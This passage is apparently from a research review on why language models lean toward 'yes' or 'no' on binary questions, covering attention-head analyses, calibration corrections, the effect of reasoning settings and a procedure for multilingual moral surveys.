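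Takayama and colleagues also report that some of the tendencies they found by rewording yes/no questions are already present in base models, and that later training doesn't fully remove them. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about cognitive biases in general. Models with the same base had more similar biases than models trained on the same instruction data, even when the researchers swapped that data between bases.

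The tendency to follow hints may have a different cause. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), four of five base models changed their answers in response to biasing cues only 0.2–4% as often as their further-trained versions did. The exception seems to be Qwen2.5, whose developers used instruction-trained models to filter its original training text and write some of it. The low rates in the other four may be compatible with Takayama and colleagues' findings, because a leading phrase may make a base model somewhat more likely to say "yes", but not enough to change its answer.

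### Saying "no" when knowledge is missing

*Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment*, by Yu, Song and colleagues (2024), tested models on difficult questions that have correct answers. The researchers asked the models to confirm a proposed answer, as in "What is 1+1? Is the answer 2?". Most models said "yes" too rarely, which they call negative bias. On school maths problems, Mistral-7B accepted only 16% of the correct answers, but Gemma-7B accepted 84%.

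Yu and colleagues traced the lean to attention heads, components that control how much each earlier word influences what the model writes next. Their prompt told the model to answer "Yes or No". If a head gives these two words the weights y and n, its score at each later position in the prompt is

(y + n) × log(n / y)

The score is zero when a head gives "Yes" and "No" equal weight, and positive when "No" gets more. For example, weights of 0.1 on "Yes" and 0.3 on "No" give a score of about 0.44. The total score across all heads correlated with a model's confidence in "no", with coefficients from 0.36 to 0.63. Mostly the same heads scored highest on different kinds of question, which is consistent with a preference that doesn't depend on the content. But the prompt names "No" last, so a head that favours the last option would also score highly.

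To test the mechanism, Yu and colleagues retrained the highest-scoring heads on questions the model had wrongly answered "no". Mistral then accepted 78% of the correct answers to the maths problems, but its overall accuracy rose only from 50.1% to 51.2%. The published figures imply that its yes rate rose from about 16% to 77%, so the retraining mostly replaced a bias toward "no" with one toward "yes". Retraining many other parts of a model on questions whose answer is always "yes" might cause the same shift. However, retraining randomly chosen heads gave worse results, which is some evidence that the selected heads matter.

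Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, asked whether models say "no" because they lack knowledge. They first tested what each of four models knew, letting it say that it didn't know, and sorted the questions into those it knew, those it got wrong and those it couldn't answer. They then put each question in two forms, one answered with yes or no and one with a choice between two more specific options. Their measure for each form is

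Δ = accuracy when "no" is correct − accuracy when "yes" is correct

The negative bias score is half the difference between the two values of Δ. If a model gets 80% of the "no" questions and 50% of the "yes" questions right in the yes/no form, Δ is 0.30. If it gets 70% and 60% right when choosing between options, Δ is 0.10, and the score is (0.30 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.10.

The bias was strongest on questions where the models lacked knowledge, with a positive score in 24 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. Supplying the relevant facts reduced the bias, and allowing the answer "Unanswerable" usually did too. On questions it couldn't answer, Qwen2.5-7B changed 94% of its "no" answers to "Unanswerable" but only 30–46% of its "yes" answers, so many of the "no" answers had apparently meant "I don't know". However, Qwen also withdrew 60% of its correct "no" answers on questions it had known.

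Song and colleagues describe "no" as a shortcut that models take when they lack knowledge. A constant preference for the word would look similar, since it too would affect answers most when a model is unsure. Their comparison gives the second explanation some support. General caution would lead models to reject claims they knew nothing about, but they showed no consistent tendency to do so when choosing between specific options.

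### Evidence from other languages

Bhatt and Ivanova, Yu and colleagues, and Song and colleagues all used English questions, so they did not test the predictions about languages. The multilingual experiments provide only hints. Braun's German and Polish results show no common direction and come from different texts. In FAR-6, more than half of the variation in the lean toward "no" is specific to particular combinations of model and language. Word frequencies shared by all the models would shift them all in the same way, but companies train their models on different texts, so the frequencies may differ.

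The caution and weak-command explanations both assume that models do worse in some languages, and there is good evidence that they do. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports that asking trivia questions in English raised accuracy by 21 percentage points when the answer was also in English and by 12 when it wasn't. But lower accuracy doesn't imply more "no" answers. Shah and colleagues found that models chose the agreeing reply about half the time in the lowest-resource languages, which fits weak command better than caution.

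A more direct test would be to ask base and further-trained models the same factual questions in several languages, with and without the relevant facts. If caution causes the differences between languages, supplying the facts should shrink them. If word frequency causes them, they should mostly remain when the facts are supplied and disappear when the models answer with neutral labels instead of "yes" or "no".

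### Subtracting a preference for the answer word

A researcher can correct a bias without knowing its cause. In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova start with about 100 calibration questions, half of which have the correct answer "yes". They average the log probability the model gives each answer word across these questions. For each new question, they subtract each word's average from its log probability and choose the word with the higher result.

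| Invented example | "Yes" | "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the calibration questions | −1.2 | −0.5 |
| Value on a new question | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| Value minus average | +0.3 | −0.1 |

On the new question, the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.41 and "No" 0.55, so it would answer "no". But it usually favours "No" by more than this, so the corrected answer is "yes". The correction would not change a firm answer, such as 0.98 for "No" and 0.01 for "Yes".

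The earlier paper used an equivalent method, which removed between 91% and 106% of the average bias. (It describes adding the correction to "Yes" and subtracting it from "No", which would increase the bias, but the results imply the opposite signs.) The correction can greatly improve accuracy when bias masks a model's ability to answer correctly. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B gave the same answer to 91% of a set of reading-comprehension questions, and the correction raised its accuracy from 59% to about 88%.

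The method removes any constant preference between the two answers, whether for the word, its position or the verdict, but doesn't distinguish between them. It requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. It also requires a balanced answer key, which moral questions don't have. If the model judges 80% of the calibration acts to be wrong, subtracting the average removes some of its actual moral judgment along with the bias. Calibrating on pairs of reversed questions would avoid this if the two terms are true opposites.

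A correction also has to match the conditions in which researchers use it. Bhatt and Ivanova counted a transferred correction as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the reduction in bias and the gain in accuracy. Only 10% of transfers between models, 10% between prompts and 22% between datasets succeeded. On average, corrections transferred from another model or prompt slightly increased the bias. They didn't test transfer between languages, but translating a questionnaire changes the prompt, the questions and the answer words at once, so a correction fitted in English could easily make German answers worse. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* also suggests calibration as a remedy for the extreme preferences it finds in current models.

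### Changing the questions or the reading

Researchers can ask each question in its original and reversed wording and average the answers without needing probabilities or an answer key. If they also reverse the order of the options, a constant preference for a word, position or verdict no longer decides which side the average favours, but it can still make the judgment look weaker. With the curve Huang fitted to his moral dilemmas, a model with a stance of 0.2 and a w of 0.2 endorses an action 73% of the time if the wording has no effect. If the wording adds a push of 0.4, the model endorses the action 95% of the time under one wording and 27% under the other, an average of 61%. A model with a strong bias in German and none in English would therefore seem less decided in German, even if its underlying stance were the same in both. Averaging also can't distinguish answers of "neither" from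 an even split between the two sides.

Asking a model to choose between two lettered statements removes the words "yes" and "no" from the reply, and the answer stays clear even after a negative question. Preferences for a particular letter, for the second statement and for the term used in the question remain, so a researcher has to vary the letters, the order and the keying. The format also forces a model to choose when it would otherwise say "neither".

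Reading the whole sentence solves the problem that "yes" can mean different things in different languages. It can't correct for anything that influences the judgment itself, for example if a model that has to begin with "no" then writes a sentence to match. The results also depend on who reads the sentences and how undecided replies are counted.

### Does reasoning remove the bias?

Letting a model reason before answering sometimes removes most of a bias. In Huang's tests, reasoning shrank the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers to "approve" and "oppose" questions by 0.70, from −0.91. The gap shrank by 0.31 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 0.28 for Claude Opus 5.

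GPT-5.6 Luna's gap on yes/no questions stayed almost the same at three reasoning settings (−0.08, −0.07 and −0.09), but its preference for the affirmative verdict, measured with lettered answers, fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then +0.22. Testing with yes/no questions alone would have missed this improvement. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, the highest setting nearly removed the model's preference for the last option but not its preference for the word "no". GPT-5.4 mini's gap rose from almost zero to +0.19 at the middle setting, then fell to +0.11 at the highest.

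The name of a setting is also a poor guide to how much reasoning took place. At the low setting, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote no reasoning on 99% of requests, and Luna wrote none on 61%. Song and colleagues found that asking their older models to reason step by step usually increased the negative bias. Their measure compares two answer formats, so it isn't equivalent to Huang's, but together the results show that reasoning can't be treated as a general correction. Both studies used English questions.

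### A procedure for a multilingual survey

Huang and colleagues recommend either reading the whole sentence or using balanced lettered statements. They also recommend reporting b beside any yes/no score. The following procedure is based on their advice and on the problems in the other experiments.

1. Choose one reference proposition for each story and write the questions separately in each language. Use at least two pairs of opposed terms, and ask native speakers whether an act could fall between them. Avoid negative questions and phrases that invite agreement.
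2. Prepare two independent translations of each story. The difference between their results within a language shows how large a difference translation alone can produce.
3. Ask every question in both keyings, in separate requests, and repeat each several times. Include both clear and contested stories, since firm judgments hide a habit.
4. Collect answers as free sentences and as lettered statements. Present the statements in both orders and vary which letter goes with which. Add a "neither" statement in a separate version to see how often the forced choice matters.
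5. Have a model from a different company classify the sentences, and have native speakers check a sample in every language. Report undecided replies as their own category.
6. Calculate s and b for each model and language, separately for clear and contested stories. If the survey has to use yes/no answers, fit any correction within the same model, language and prompt, and check it on questions that played no part in the fitting.
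7. Keep the reasoning setting the same across languages, and record the model version, the date and how much reasoning the model actually wrote.
8. Treat a difference in s between languages as a difference in judgment only if it appears in both answer formats and is clearly larger than the difference between the two translations. If the formats disagree, publish both results instead of averaging them.

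With 50 stories, six languages, two translations, two pairs of terms, both keyings and three repetitions, this takes 7,200 free sentences and 14,400 lettered answers per model, before the "neither" version. If the budget is smaller, it is better to cut stories or languages than to use only one wording, because the answers to a reversed question cannot be calculated later if the models were never asked it.
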